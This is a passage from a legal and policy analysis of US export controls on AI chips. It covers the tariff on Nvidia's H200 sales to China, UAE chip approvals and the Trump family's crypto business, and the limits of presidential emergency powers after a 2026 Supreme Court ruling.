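Kress gave no reason. According to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China*, Huang had resigned the week before, facing allegations of an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, and Nvidia's China sales were under heightened scrutiny. BIS had also released its rule on remote access to chips two days earlier, though the rule mainly concerned data centers in other countries. China's own restrictions are a more obvious obstacle. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November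 because Beijing would not approve large imports, two people told Reuters in a report carried by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the stockpile as sold, or the anonymous sources may have overestimated it. Either way, the Chinese government limited these sales more than Congress or any American court did.

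### The case for the sales and the case against

The January rule sets limits on what Nvidia and its competitors can sell, and how much:

- **Performance:** a chip's total processing performance must be below 21,000 units, and its memory must transfer less than 6,500 gigabytes per second.
- **Supply:** the exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take manufacturing capacity from chips for American customers.
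- **Volume:** the total processing performance of a product shipped to China cannot exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers.
- **Use:** the buyer must have procedures to prevent unauthorized access, and the exporter must certify that the chips are not for military use.

The H200 scores about 15,800 units of processing performance and AMD's MI325X about 20,900, so both qualify. Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000, does not.

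Supporters argue that this policy keeps the United States a generation ahead while Chinese developers continue to write software for Nvidia's chips. They say every order Nvidia wins also deprives Huawei of a sale and of money it could have spent on better chips. They also argue that a ban encourages smuggling, which avoids the conditions attached to licensed sales. AsiaOne reports that Chinese buyers have turned to intermediaries when legal supply was short. In October, sellers in mainland China were offering servers with banned Blackwell chips for more than 20 million yuan each.

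Opponents reply that China's main problem is a shortage of good chips, which the H200 relieves. Chinese alternatives do not yet match the H200's capabilities, which are particularly useful for training models. Opponents also doubt that a certificate can keep a chip from military use. In January 2026 Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that the Chinese military later used (Nellis 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). BIS's laboratory test cannot settle this concern because it measures only a chip's speed.

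Much of the disagreement is about whether an H200 sold in China replaces a Chinese chip or adds to the total. If Huawei could make enough chips for everyone, American sales would mostly take its customers. But an eight-chip H200 server cost about three times as much in mainland China in October 2026 as it had a year earlier, which suggests that buyers couldn't get enough computing power from any source. In such a shortage, Huawei can sell the chips it makes despite American competition, so most imported chips add capacity.

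Beijing's policy also weakens the argument about dependence. Chinese officials reportedly planned to let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training while steering them toward Chinese processors for inference. China would then get American chips for the work its own chips do worst and keep a protected market for Huawei. On the other hand, the plan to ration H200s suggests that Beijing believes Chinese companies would otherwise come to rely on them.

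Nvidia can also keep Chinese customers without selling them the H200. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than three million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with export controls, at a total list price of over $35 billion. That is more than fourteen times Nvidia's reported revenue from licensed chips in the October quarter.

The computing power at stake depends heavily on how many chips China admits. An H200 has the same processing speed as an H100, so the Diffusion Rule's general allocation of about 50,000 H100s for each Tier 2 country is a useful comparison.

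| Number of H200s | Source of the figure | Multiple of a Diffusion Rule country allocation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent by August 2026 | 0.4 |
| Under 200,000 | Reported total that Beijing might approve | Under 4 |
| 600,000 | Reported stockpile in Hong Kong | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | Ten approved companies, if each could buy 100,000 | 20 |

The first row would matter to a few companies but would hardly change the balance between the two countries. The last two rows would add a lot to China's supply of advanced chips, even though the H200 is no longer Nvidia's best product.

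The 25 percent tariff makes the chips more expensive for Chinese buyers or less profitable for Nvidia, and it gives taxpayers some return from a risky trade. But if selling a chip is dangerous, the tariff does not make it safer, and it gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales. According to the Congressional Research Service, former officials who object to trading away export controls have raised the same concern about revenue.

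### Whether the tariff adjusts imports

Presidents can use Section 232 to charge money. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the Supreme Court let President Gerald Ford impose license fees on imported oil. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, its February 2026 ruling on emergency tariffs, the Court described Section 232 as a law that authorizes duties. Critics of the chip tariff therefore focus on its purpose. They argue that it does not reduce imports and exists to charge for exports.

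The facts give them a good deal of support. Most of the chips bound for China enter the United States only because BIS requires testing there. Commerce found that the United States relies too heavily on foreign chips, yet the proclamation exempts nearly every chip that Americans would use. The administration also made its 15 percent deal about four months before the secretary reported his findings. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a court could see the policy as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs," the reverse of what Section 232 allows.

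The technical definitions in the proclamation support the same conclusion. They cover two narrow ranges of processing performance and memory speed, one that includes the H200 and another that includes the MI325X. Blackwell chips, which American data centers import in much larger numbers, fall outside both ranges. A tariff designed to reduce dependence on Taiwanese factories would probably have covered them first.

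Defenders can reply that the tariff might still apply to some chips for domestic use, and that a company can avoid it by making its China-bound chips in the United States. Encouraging domestic production is a normal aim of Section 232. Courts have also traditionally deferred to presidents on tariffs, although *Loper Bright* may weaken that deference. The result probably depends on how far a judge will look past the policy's form. Trump formally imposed a tariff on an imported product after the required investigation, but the government itself created the import by routing China-bound chips through the United States. The Court warned in *Algonquin* that Section 232 does not authorize every action with "even a remote impact on imports," so a judge would have some precedent for considering that routing.

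### ECRA's ban on license fees

Under ECRA, "no fee may be charged in connection with" submitting, processing or considering a license application. Critics argue that the tariff is effectively such a fee. Trump announced the license and the payment as a single deal, and the administration issued the rule and the proclamation within a day of each other. Pillsbury describes the BIS rule as implementing the December announcement, which included the 25 percent payment. The two documents also cover much the same chips, though the proclamation does not explicitly connect them, as the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent notes in *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*.

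The best reply is that the ban's wording covers the submission, processing and consideration of an application, and BIS charges nothing for those steps. An exporter whose application fails owes no tariff unless it has already imported the chips, and one that made its chips in Arizona could get a license and pay nothing. On this reading, Congress meant to stop BIS from charging for handling applications and did not address tariffs under other laws.

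Critics can answer that "in connection with" is a broad phrase, and that the ban would achieve little if an agency could avoid it by having the customs service collect the money. No court appears to have interpreted the clause, so either side could win. The critics' argument was stronger against the August 2025 deal, in which companies would have paid the government directly in return for licenses. No other statute authorized that payment, whereas the government can cite a separate law for the tariff.

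The fee ban is worded as the kind of explicit prohibition that *Changji Esquel* requires. A challenger would still have to persuade the court that the ban clearly covers a tariff, not just that this is the better reading.

### The Constitution's ban on export taxes

The Export Clause reads, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Southern delegates to the Constitutional Convention of 1787 wanted it because they feared a northern majority would tax their crops. The clause binds Congress as well as the president, so Congress could not fix a violation by passing a new statute.

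The Supreme Court has read the clause strictly. It has struck down a tax on bills of lading, the documents that accompany shipped goods, because nearly every export needs one. It also rejected a tax on marine insurance for exports in *United States v. IBM* (1996). But it allows general taxes that also apply to exporters, such as a tax on a company's whole net income. The government can also charge exporters a "user fee" for services if the fee roughly matches their use of them. In *United States v. U.S. Shoe* (1998), a harbor charge failed that test because the government based it on the value of the cargo.

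A tariff of 25 percent of a chip's value would have the same problem, and the administration does not appear to have defended it as a user fee. The administration's better defense is that the tariff is a tax on imports. The importer owes it when the chips enter the country, whether or not they ever leave, and it might also apply to some chips for domestic use. Chips made in the United States could be exported to China without incurring it.

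Critics answer that the chips enter the United States only so they can be re-exported, so a tax on their entry would fall on "goods in course of exportation," which the Court has said the clause protects. The refusal of drawback strengthens this argument, because importers normally get back almost all the duty they paid on goods they export.

Sending the chips through the United States made a Section 232 tariff available to the administration, but it may also have brought the payment under the Export Clause by making the chips look like American exports. The president could not have put an import tariff on chips that never entered the country. Chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China, however, do not obviously count as "exported from any State," so the Export Clause might not have applied to a payment on them. Of the three objections, the Export Clause objection seems to fit best with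 existing Supreme Court decisions, provided that a court treats the stop in the United States as part of a single journey to China.

### Why nobody may sue

Nvidia would clearly have an injury if it paid the tariff. IBM and U.S. Shoe brought their Export Clause cases after paying charges on their exports. Nvidia could likewise seek a refund at the Court of International Trade, which hears tariff disputes. Companies generally have two years to do this. If Nvidia declared its chips at their sale price, the tariff on $2.4 billion of sales would be about $600 million.

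Nvidia could win a lawsuit over the payment and still lose the Chinese market, because the government could respond by refusing the licenses, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Nvidia is better off keeping 75 percent of the revenue from these sales than losing the sales altogether, and AMD has the same incentive not to sue. Nvidia's decision to stop shipping in November weakens its incentive, because it now has fewer H200 sales to protect. But it still needs permission from BIS to sell its other advanced chips abroad, so a lawsuit could put far more than $600 million at risk.

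Other possible plaintiffs would struggle to show that the arrangement harmed them. An American data center company could complain that chips it wanted to buy went to China, but it would have to prove that it would otherwise have received them, and BIS already makes exporters certify that American orders come first. A company that brought H200s into the United States on the way to a third country might have to pay the tariff and could challenge it, but few would do this when they could ship directly from Taiwan.

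On January 14, 2026, the day of the tariff proclamation, two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware for records of its agreements to pay the Commerce Department. They alleged possible conflicts of interest and unlawful dealings with the White House (Montgomery, 2026, *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China*). Delaware law lets shareholders inspect a company's records if they have a credible reason to suspect wrongdoing, and they often use what they find to sue the directors on the company's behalf.

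The records case could not cancel the payment, because the shareholders asked only for documents. A later suit against the directors might force a court to consider ECRA's fee ban, since Delaware law bars directors from knowingly breaking the law, even for profit. But the ban restricts only what the government may charge, so the directors could argue that Nvidia was the victim of any violation. Payments since January 2026 would be even easier to defend, because a company must pay the tariffs on its imports.

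An Intel shareholder has more directly challenged a different Trump administration deal, in which Intel agreed in August 2025 to give the federal government a stake of about 10 percent. Richard Paisner sued in Delaware in March 2026, calling the deal illegal and "extortionary," and the Commerce Department moved the case to federal court the next month, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). Nvidia's shareholders would find it harder to show a loss than Intel's, who can point to the stake the government now owns, because Nvidia's deal let it sell $2.4 billion of chips to China that it could not otherwise have sold there.

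## Chip approvals for the United Arab Emirates and the president's family business

The 25 percent payment on Nvidia's China sales goes to the Treasury. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE) case, foreign money went to a company that Trump partly owned, and his administration then allowed the UAE to buy some of the world's best AI chips. The payment to the company and the chip approvals are both well established, but no public evidence shows that one caused the other, and the White House denies any connection. The main federal conflict-of-interest law exempts the president, and the other checks are hard to use.

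| Date | Chips for the UAE | World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 16, 2025 | | Emirati investors agree to buy 49 percent for $500 million |
| May 1, 2025 | | Eric Trump announces that the Emirati fund MGX will use the company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment |
| May 15, 2025 | Trump and the UAE's president unveil a giant AI campus | |
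| November 19, 2025 | The Commerce Department lets the Emirati company G42 buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips | |
| January 2026 | | *The Wall Street Journal* reveals the sale of the 49 percent stake |
| Mid-2026 | | Trump's financial disclosure shows nearly $263 million from the sale |
| July 10, 2026 | BIS drops the license requirement for G42 and the UAE government | |

### The chip agreement

Two days after the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, Trump announced in Abu Dhabi a five-gigawatt data center campus, the largest outside the United States. G42, a state-backed AI company, would build it and run it with American companies, according to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president.

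The official announcement did not include the number of chips. Two people familiar with the preliminary agreement said that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, possibly until 2030, and that 100,000 of them would go to G42, according to Malay Mail (2025). In return, the UAE promised to prevent diversion and to reserve the campus's computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. It also committed to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

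Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports that the first licenses covered only data centers that American companies operate and included no chips for G42. In November 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. If a GB300 has at least the processing performance of a B200, G42's share comes to about 1.26 billion units, compared with the Diffusion Rule's general allocation of 790 million for the whole country.

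BIS went much further in July 2026 with a rule published in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The rule lets UAE government agencies, G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 receive advanced AI chips without a license, along with eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, and they will have to apply to keep it if they have not become American companies by then. BIS also "intends to favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund that Tahnoon chairs. When other companies apply for license-free status, the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The rule gives the Defense Department no role in that decision.

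The law firm Squire Patton Boggs argues that press reports exaggerated the change, because the rule widens access to license exceptions and BIS must approve each recipient by name. That criticism is fair for military goods and satellites, but the named recipients need no license for AI chips unless a separate restriction on dangerous uses or users applies.

### The money

Trump, his three sons and the family of Steve Witkoff, now his Middle East envoy, founded World Liberty Financial in 2024. Its only product at launch was a cryptocurrency token, which it sold to investors for $550 million. Four days before Trump's inauguration, two of Tahnoon's lieutenants signed a contract to buy 49 percent of the company for $500 million, as Weiss (2026) recounts in *How a 'spy sheikh' bought 49% of the Trump family's flagship crypto*. Both men also held top positions at G42 when the sale became public.

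The buyers' first installment was $250 million. Trump family entities received $187 million of it, and at least $31 million was due to entities linked to Witkoff's family, according to Bloomberg News' *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump's Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026), which summarizes the *Journal*'s investigation.

Trump's disclosure form confirms that he profited personally. Fortune (2026) reports that two of his entities received nearly $263 million in net proceeds from the sale, which fits the *Journal*'s figures. The Trump entities took about three-quarters of the first installment, and the same share of $500 million would be $375 million. In a July letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Democrats note that Trump's relatives own 30 percent of the main Trump entity. If the president owns the other 70 percent, his share would be $262.5 million.

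In March 2025 MGX announced that it would invest $2 billion in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. It paid in USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar. The Trumps did not receive the $2 billion, but a stablecoin issuer holds a dollar in reserve for each token, invests the reserves and usually keeps the interest. At a hypothetical 4 percent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation. The deal also gave the newly launched USD1 a large customer. Binance's chief executive said MGX had chosen USD1, according to FintecDaily's *Circle 股东、孙宇晨先后起诉，特朗普家族加密生意 WLFI 争议不断* (2026).

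Tahnoon and other investors now hold 49 percent of the holding company for a bank that World Liberty plans to open, according to The Block's *UAE 'spy sheikh' takes 49% stake in Trump family's bank venture* (2026). A federal bank regulator gave the bank preliminary approval in the summer of 2026.

### Did the money influence the approvals?

Democrats in Congress say that the UAE's investment in the Trump family's business influenced US policy. In June 2026, senators alleged that the UAE had received a series of favorable decisions after investing, as IANS's *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy* (2026) reports. After the July rule, Senator Warren called the arrangement a "corrupt deal."

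World Liberty has confirmed the sale but calls any link to chips "100% false." Its spokesman told reporters that Trump and Witkoff had no part in the deal and had not been involved in the company since taking office, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026). The White House says that Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children and that he takes no part in business deals that would affect his official duties. A person close to Witkoff said he was briefed on the G42 negotiations but did not take part. G42 did not immediately respond to Weiss's questions. Before the stake became public, the UAE's ambassador attributed the November approvals to "sustained engagement between both governments" (Al Otaiba's *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, 2025).

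The White House's defense addresses who manages the assets, but who profits from them matters more. Trump's children can run the trust while he knows what it owns and receives the proceeds. The sale also stayed secret for a year, and Tahnoon was on the other side of both the business deal and the chip negotiations.

Still, timing and overlapping names are weak evidence that the approvals were given in exchange for payments. The *CNBC* report *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) found nothing in the July rule to show that the payments influenced it. Saudi Arabia's Humain, which had no known stake in World Liberty, also received the same chip allowance as G42 on the same day. That comparison is limited because the Trump Organization has licensed its name to property projects in Saudi Arabia, and the July rule favored only the UAE.

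The agreement also had a serious strategic case before any money changed hands. The Biden administration had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024 and had supported Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 that year, after G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm with no obvious stake in the agreement, argues that the Gulf has the capital and energy for large data centers and that American technology companies will profit from them. If American companies operate about 80 percent of the chips, they keep day-to-day control over most of the computing power. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) makes a similar case for "Compute Diplomacy," but the institute has taken large donations from the UAE.

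SemiAnalysis also warns of security risks. Fortune (2025) reported that people briefed on the negotiations raised concerns that China could obtain the chips. Reasonable officials could decide either way given these risks, so it is hard to tell from the decision alone whether a private interest affected it.

### The conflict-of-interest statute

The federal conflict-of-interest law, Section 208 of Title 18, makes it a crime for an executive branch official to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that affects the official's own finances, even if no corruption is involved. A willful violation can bring up to five years in prison. But Section 202 excludes the president and vice president from this law.

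In 1989, Congress wrote the president's exemption from section 208, the federal conflict-of-interest law, into statute, following the Justice Department's earlier reading of it. A cabinet secretary with a conflict can step aside and let a deputy decide, but the Constitution gives the president's powers to one person, and nearly every major economic decision could affect a wealthy president's investments. A president can avoid most of these problems by selling assets or putting them in a blind trust, as several presidents have done, but section 208 does not require it.

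The law does cover Witkoff and Commerce Secretary Lutnick. Only the Justice Department can prosecute them, and it would have to prove that an official took a substantial part in the chip decision and knew it would have a direct and predictable effect on a financial interest the statute covers. Those interests include a spouse's and a minor child's but not an adult child's, so the shares of Witkoff's grown sons would not count by themselves. Being briefed on a negotiation probably isn't substantial participation.

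Removing the president's exemption from section 208 might not have changed much in this case. A chip license directly benefits G42, and World Liberty doesn't sell or need chips. Trump's possible interest was in keeping a rich business partner satisfied, which section 208 may not cover. A better rule would cover decisions about anyone who owns a large share of an official's business.

### The Emoluments Clauses

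The Constitution's Foreign Emoluments Clause forbids federal officeholders to accept any present or "emolument" from a "King, Prince, or foreign State" without the consent of Congress. The Domestic Emoluments Clause does not apply to Emirati money because it bars only extra payments to the president from the federal government or the states.

Three sets of plaintiffs sued Trump under these clauses in 2017: the watchdog group CREW with hotel and restaurant competitors, the governments of Maryland and the District of Columbia, and more than 200 Democratic members of Congress. The members of Congress lost in 2020, when the D.C. Circuit held that individual legislators cannot sue over an injury to Congress as a whole, a ruling that still stands. Appeals courts let the other two cases go forward, but the Supreme Court ended both as moot in January 2021, after Trump left office, as CREW's *Donald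 Trump's violations of the Constitution's Emoluments Clauses* recounts. The Court also vacated the two appeals decisions that had favored the plaintiffs, so they do not bind later judges.

On October 22, 2026, J. Benjamin Greenberg, a shareholder in the stablecoin company Circle, tried the competitors' theory by suing Trump, Witkoff and World Liberty on Circle's behalf. FintecDaily reports that the suit covers the $500 million stake and the MGX transaction, and seeks damages, the return of profits, and disclosure of any other foreign cryptocurrency payments to Trump. To show standing, Greenberg would need evidence that Circle lost business because of these deals. Such a loss is plausible for the MGX transaction, because MGX might have paid in Circle's stablecoin instead, but it would be much harder to show for the sale of a stake in World Liberty.

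Even with standing, Greenberg would have to win several disputed points:

- **The president's office.** The Justice Department has long assumed that the clause covers presidents, but some scholars disagree.
- **The meaning of "emolument."** During Trump's first term, government lawyers said that it meant payment for official services or something similar. Two trial judges adopted a broader meaning that included profits from ordinary business.
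- **The source of the money.** Tahnoon is a senior official and a royal, but he could have been investing his own wealth and not the state's.
- **The date.** The clause restricts people who hold office. Trump signed no contract as president, so a court may look at when he received each payment.

Standing is likely to remain the main obstacle. In May 2026, a nonprofit and several Miami residents sued under the domestic emoluments clause over land that Florida had provided for Trump's presidential library, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Sistrunk Seeds v. Trump*. The law professor Josh Blackman responded in *The Domestic Emoluments Clause Returns To The Trump Presidential Library in Miami* (2026) that the plaintiffs "have no standing". Winning an emoluments case would also not necessarily cancel any chip approval, since the clause forbids accepting the money and does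 not govern export licenses.

### Bribery after *Trump v. United States*

Bribery law has no exemption like the one in section 208, but prosecutors must prove that an official corruptly sought or accepted something of value in return for being influenced in an official act. The Emirati investors received 49 percent of a company for their $500 million, so prosecutors would have to show that the investors were also paying for chips. The timing is also a problem because the bribery statute covers people selected for federal office but defines them as people nominated or appointed, which may not include a president-elect.

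The Supreme Court made such a case harder in *Trump v. United States* (2024). It ruled 6–3 that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, such as pardons, at least presumptive immunity for other official acts, and no immunity for unofficial acts. Licensing chips is probably in the middle category because the power comes from a statute, though a president could argue that negotiating with the UAE was a core power. Prosecutors can overcome the presumption only by showing that the charge would not intrude on the functions of the executive branch.

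The Court also limited the evidence prosecutors may use in a bribery case. They may use the public record to show what the president did, and they may show what he demanded or received, but they may not use testimony or private records from him or his advisers to examine the official act itself. A jury could therefore see the July 2026 rule and the bank transfers, but could not hear Lutnick explain why Trump wanted the rule. Justice Amy Coney Barrett refused to join this part of the opinion because she thought a jury needs to hear about both sides of an alleged exchange.

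The majority reasoned that presidents will hesitate to make difficult decisions if a successor can prosecute them and question their motives. That is a real danger in foreign policy, where presidents often reward friendly governments. But motive is what separates a bribe from a lawful business deal followed by a lawful chip license.

Only the Justice Department can bring federal charges, and it has a long-standing policy against prosecuting a sitting president. The usual time limit is five years, so the deadline for charges based only on the January 2025 contract would fall less than a year after Trump's term ends. Presidential immunity doesn't protect his relatives or officials, but he can pardon them. Congress can impeach a president for bribery under its own standard of proof, but conviction takes two-thirds of the Senate.

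### Inspectors general and the export statute

The Commerce Department's inspector general can start an audit without a plaintiff or proof of a crime. The office can demand BIS's records, report to Congress and refer suspected crimes to the Justice Department. It could find out whether BIS staff objected to the G42 approvals or whether the White House dictated them. But it cannot revoke an approval, and it has no authority over the White House or World Liberty.

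Inspectors general are also vulnerable to dismissal. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them at once without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. In September a federal judge ruled that the firings broke the law but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

ECRA has no rule about a president's private interests, so after *Changji Esquel* an ultra vires claim is almost hopeless. A challenger would have a better chance under the APA, but Congress exempted ECRA decisions from it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the department's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the reason was contrived. Without the exemption, a plaintiff with standing could try the same argument against a chip approval.

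### What Congress has learned and could require

Democrats have opened several inquiries but have had little power to compel answers because the majority party controls committee subpoenas. Representative Ro Khanna began investigating Emirati payments to World Liberty in February 2026. In staff reports, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2025) and House Oversight Committee Democrats (*Professionalized Corruption*, 2026) accuse Trump of selling influence. The Judiciary report relies heavily on news stories for its figures on his crypto income, while the senators' July letter draws on Trump's own disclosure form. None of these documents establishes why officials approved the chips. In late November, a Democratic lawmaker was still questioning the timing of the stake, and the company and the White House still denied any conflict, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Family's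 $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026).

Trump's annual financial disclosure provides the best official evidence so far, but he filed it after a 45-day extension, some 17 months after the sale and seven months after G42's first approval. The law also requires presidents to report securities trades within 45 days, and the standard fee for a late report is $200. JURIST's *Trump disclosure reveals repeated lapses under ethics laws* (2026) describes a pattern of late reports, including one that covered more than 3,600 trades.

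ECRA keeps license applications confidential, but some congressional committees can demand them. Warren invoked this power over chips for China (*Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, 2026). Committees can learn less this way about chip sales to the UAE under the July rule, because G42 no longer needs to apply for a license for each purchase.

Bills to address Trump's crypto income have mostly focused on what officials may own or promote. The End Crypto Corruption Act, which Senator Jeff Merkley introduced in 2025, would bar presidents, senior officials and their families from profiting by issuing or endorsing digital assets. It would not require anyone to disclose a conflict of interest before approving an export.

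Congress could model a narrower rule on arms export law. Companies seeking licenses for large weapons sales must report certain commissions and political payments made to secure the sales, including payments to foreign officials. Congress could similarly require chip buyers and exporters to report any investment in a business owned by the president, a senior American official or a close relative of either. BIS could then send the report to Congress before an approval took effect. Such a rule would have revealed the World Liberty stake before G42 received its chips, if it also covered license-free approvals.

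Recusal is harder to design for a president, who can fire or overrule most officials asked to decide instead. Congress could avoid the problem by withholding the power, for example by requiring a new statute before BIS could approve advanced chips for a president's business partner. ECRA's authority over commercial exports comes from Congress, so such a limit would be easier to defend than an order telling the president to step aside. But a foreign government could lose access to American chips because one of its investors had bought a stake in a company tied to the president, even if the sale served American interests.

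## The 2026 tariff ruling and what emergency economic powers still allow

ECRA covers goods, software and technology, so a president who wants to stop a payment, an investment or an online service usually relies on IEEPA, which covers almost any dealing with a foreign party. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, and importers became entitled to refunds of about $166 billion. The Court left the president's other powers under the act in place, so a president could probably still use it to cut a foreign company off from American cloud computing. An order that stopped an American lab from serving users in another country would be easier to challenge, and an order to halt a training run inside the United States would probably fail.

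### How IEEPA works

IEEPA grew out of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, a wartime law that presidents later used in peacetime to restrict exports, freeze foreign assets and stop people from hoarding gold. In the 1970s congressional committees discovered that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years, as Casey and Rennack recount. Congress responded with two laws that were supposed to limit these powers, first the National Emergencies Act and then IEEPA.

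The president must first declare an emergency over a foreign threat, though neither law defines an emergency in any detail. An order under IEEPA then needs two more things:

1. **A listed action.** The president may investigate, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit a dealing, or block it during an investigation. These nine verbs apply to eleven kinds of dealing, including the use, transfer, importation and exportation of property.
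2. **A foreign interest.** A foreign country or foreign national must have "any interest" in the property involved.

The foreign-interest requirement is broad but has limits. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Treasury could not sanction part of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the source of cryptocurrency, because that part was self-executing software that nobody could own or control, and so was not property. IEEPA also makes it much easier for presidents to freeze foreign property than to confiscate it. Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, told congressional staff that the government can clearly take ownership only in certain cases of armed hostility, according to the Brookings Institution's *IEEPA and Its Limits*.

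Congress also exempted some dealings altogether, and the most important exemption for AI covers "information or informational materials." Congress added it in 1988 and widened it in 1994, partly because sanctions had restricted the exchange of books and films with countries such as Cuba. A president may not regulate or prohibit the import or export of these materials "directly or indirectly," whatever their format. The statute's examples include publications, photographs, artworks, CD-ROMs and news feeds. A separate exemption protects personal communications that transfer nothing of value.

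### Earlier uses against technology

For 17 years, IEEPA was the legal basis for the export controls that BIS now runs under ECRA. When the previous export law expired in August 2001, President George W. Bush declared that foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology was an emergency and used IEEPA to keep the old rules in force. Presidents renewed the emergency every year, and Congress did not pass a permanent replacement until 2018. The D.C. Circuit accepted the arrangement in *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. Department of Commerce* (2003), which let the department keep license applications confidential even though the law that protected them had lapsed. If Congress ever repealed ECRA, a president could probably restore the chip controls in the same way.

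In May 2019 Trump declared an emergency over communications technology from "foreign adversaries." The order let the commerce secretary block Americans from buying or using technology from companies under an adversary's control if it posed an unacceptable risk. Technology controls usually restrict exports, but this order restricted what came into the country. The Biden administration kept the order and used it in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

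In August 2020, Trump also relied on the 2019 emergency to order a ban on dealings with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok. The Commerce Department planned to remove TikTok from app stores first and then cut off its American hosting services. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the first step on September 27, hours before it was due to take effect. Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia blocked the rest a month later, after three TikTok creators sued. The government argued that it was regulating business contracts, not videos. Both judges replied that cutting off the services would indirectly restrict the videos, which were probably informational materials. Another judge blocked a similar order against the messaging app WeChat because the order probably violated users' freedom of speech.

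Biden revoked both orders in 2021 before any appeals court had settled what the exemption covers. In 2024 Congress passed a separate law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to American app stores. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, so Congress could impose restrictions that IEEPA probably prevented the president from imposing alone.

Biden's 2023 order used IEEPA to restrict American investment in China. Under the Treasury's rules, which took effect in January 2025, Americans may not invest in a Chinese developer of an AI model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and must report investments involving some smaller models. The foreign interest that IEEPA requires is easy to show because each investment involves a Chinese company. Congress wrote a similar program into the defense policy law of December 2025, so the restrictions no longer depend only on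 emergency powers.

### The tariff case

Trump declared two further emergencies in early 2025, one over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China and another over the trade deficit. He used the first to impose a 25 percent tariff on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10 percent on most Chinese goods. He used the second to impose at least 10 percent on imports from nearly every country. In one week of April 2025, the trade-deficit tariff on Chinese goods went from 34 percent to 84 percent and, the next day, to 125 percent. The drug tariff, by then 20 percent, brought the total to 145 percent.

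Two small businesses sued over the tariffs in Washington, and another five sued in the Court of International Trade, as did twelve states. The challengers won in the lower courts, but those courts paused their own rulings, so the government kept collecting the tariffs until the Supreme Court decided the case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026).

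On February 20, 2026, more than a year after Trump announced the first tariffs, the Supreme Court of the United States, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), ruled 6–3 that IEEPA authorizes no tariffs at all. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the opinion. The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation," which are 16 words apart in the statute. Roberts gave several reasons why they do not add up to a power to tax:

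- Many federal laws let agencies "regulate" something, but the government could not name one in which that power included taxation. The Securities and Exchange Commission regulates the trading of securities, for example, and cannot tax it.
- None of the other verbs in IEEPA lets a president raise revenue. They cover sanctions and controls on commerce.
- IEEPA uses the same verb for exports. If "regulate" included taxes, the act would authorize taxes on exports, which the Constitution forbids.
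- When Congress does delegate power over tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and usually sets a maximum rate, a time limit or a required investigation.

The majority did not question whether drugs or trade deficits were real emergencies. It also declined to define the limits of the president's power to regulate imports by other means. A president can still use IEEPA to ban a product or restrict how much of it enters the country.

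The ruling affects attempts to combine export controls with payments, as the administration did with Nvidia. Under IEEPA, a president might ban American companies from selling a service to China and then license exceptions, but probably could not sell those licenses for a share of the revenue. The chip tariff remains in force for now because it rests on Section 232, which the Court distinguished from IEEPA.

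### The split over major questions

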